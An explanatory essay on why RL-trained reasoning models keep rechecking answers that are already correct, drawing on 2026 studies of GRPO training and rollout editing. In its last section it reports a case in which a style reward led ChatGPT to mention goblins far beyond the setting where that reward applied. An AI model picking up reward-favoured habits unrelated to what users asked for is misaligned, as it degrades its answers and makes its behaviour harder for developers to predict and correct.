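No published study appears to have run this comparison, but reasoning models take many steps that don't change the result. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) asked five models for a trial answer after each reasoning step and found the earliest step where the trial answer matched the final one. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning came after that point. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports that models often recheck their work, and that most rechecks find no error and don't change the outcome.

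These figures don't show that models value checking for its own sake. In the drafted-answer example, at least 80% of checks change nothing, yet checking every draft raises accuracy from 80% to 90%. A check looks pointless to someone who knows the answer is already right, but the policy may be unable to distinguish right drafts from wrong ones without checking.

Training on final answers alone can strengthen a model's habit of checking well past the point where it helps. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO, without step labels or a critic, rewarding only a right answer and the correct format. Words associated with checking became more common both before and after the model first reached the right answer. The model also repeated its answer more often in successful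 attempts at a problem than in failed ones.

Wei, Shi and colleagues blame the needless checks at the end of successful solutions on GRPO, which gives every part of such a solution the same credit. This can't fully explain them, because once a solution has reached the right answer, stopping would earn the same credit as checking again, so on average the update makes neither more likely. It seems more likely that training strengthened checking on doubtful answers and the habit spread to answers that were already right.

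Their remedy changes the credit only in those contexts. They cut a successful solution shortly after the right answer appears, have the model finish it from there, and score the shortened version above the original. Training on these pairs shortened the reasoning without hurting performance, and most of the reduction came after the right answer. The model could therefore unlearn the habit when training favoured stopping there.

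OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a habit that spread beyond the context where it was rewarded. A reward meant to encourage ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The reward applied only when the personality was switched on, yet during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with the personality off as with it on.

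GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. It had learned partly from text containing them, including text written by earlier models, so this case doesn't show a single model keeping a habit after the reward for it was removed. The reward was also for style rather than reasoning, and OpenAI didn't compare it with a critic. OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the creatures. A habit can therefore spread to settings where it isn't rewarded and still be suppressed by an instruction.
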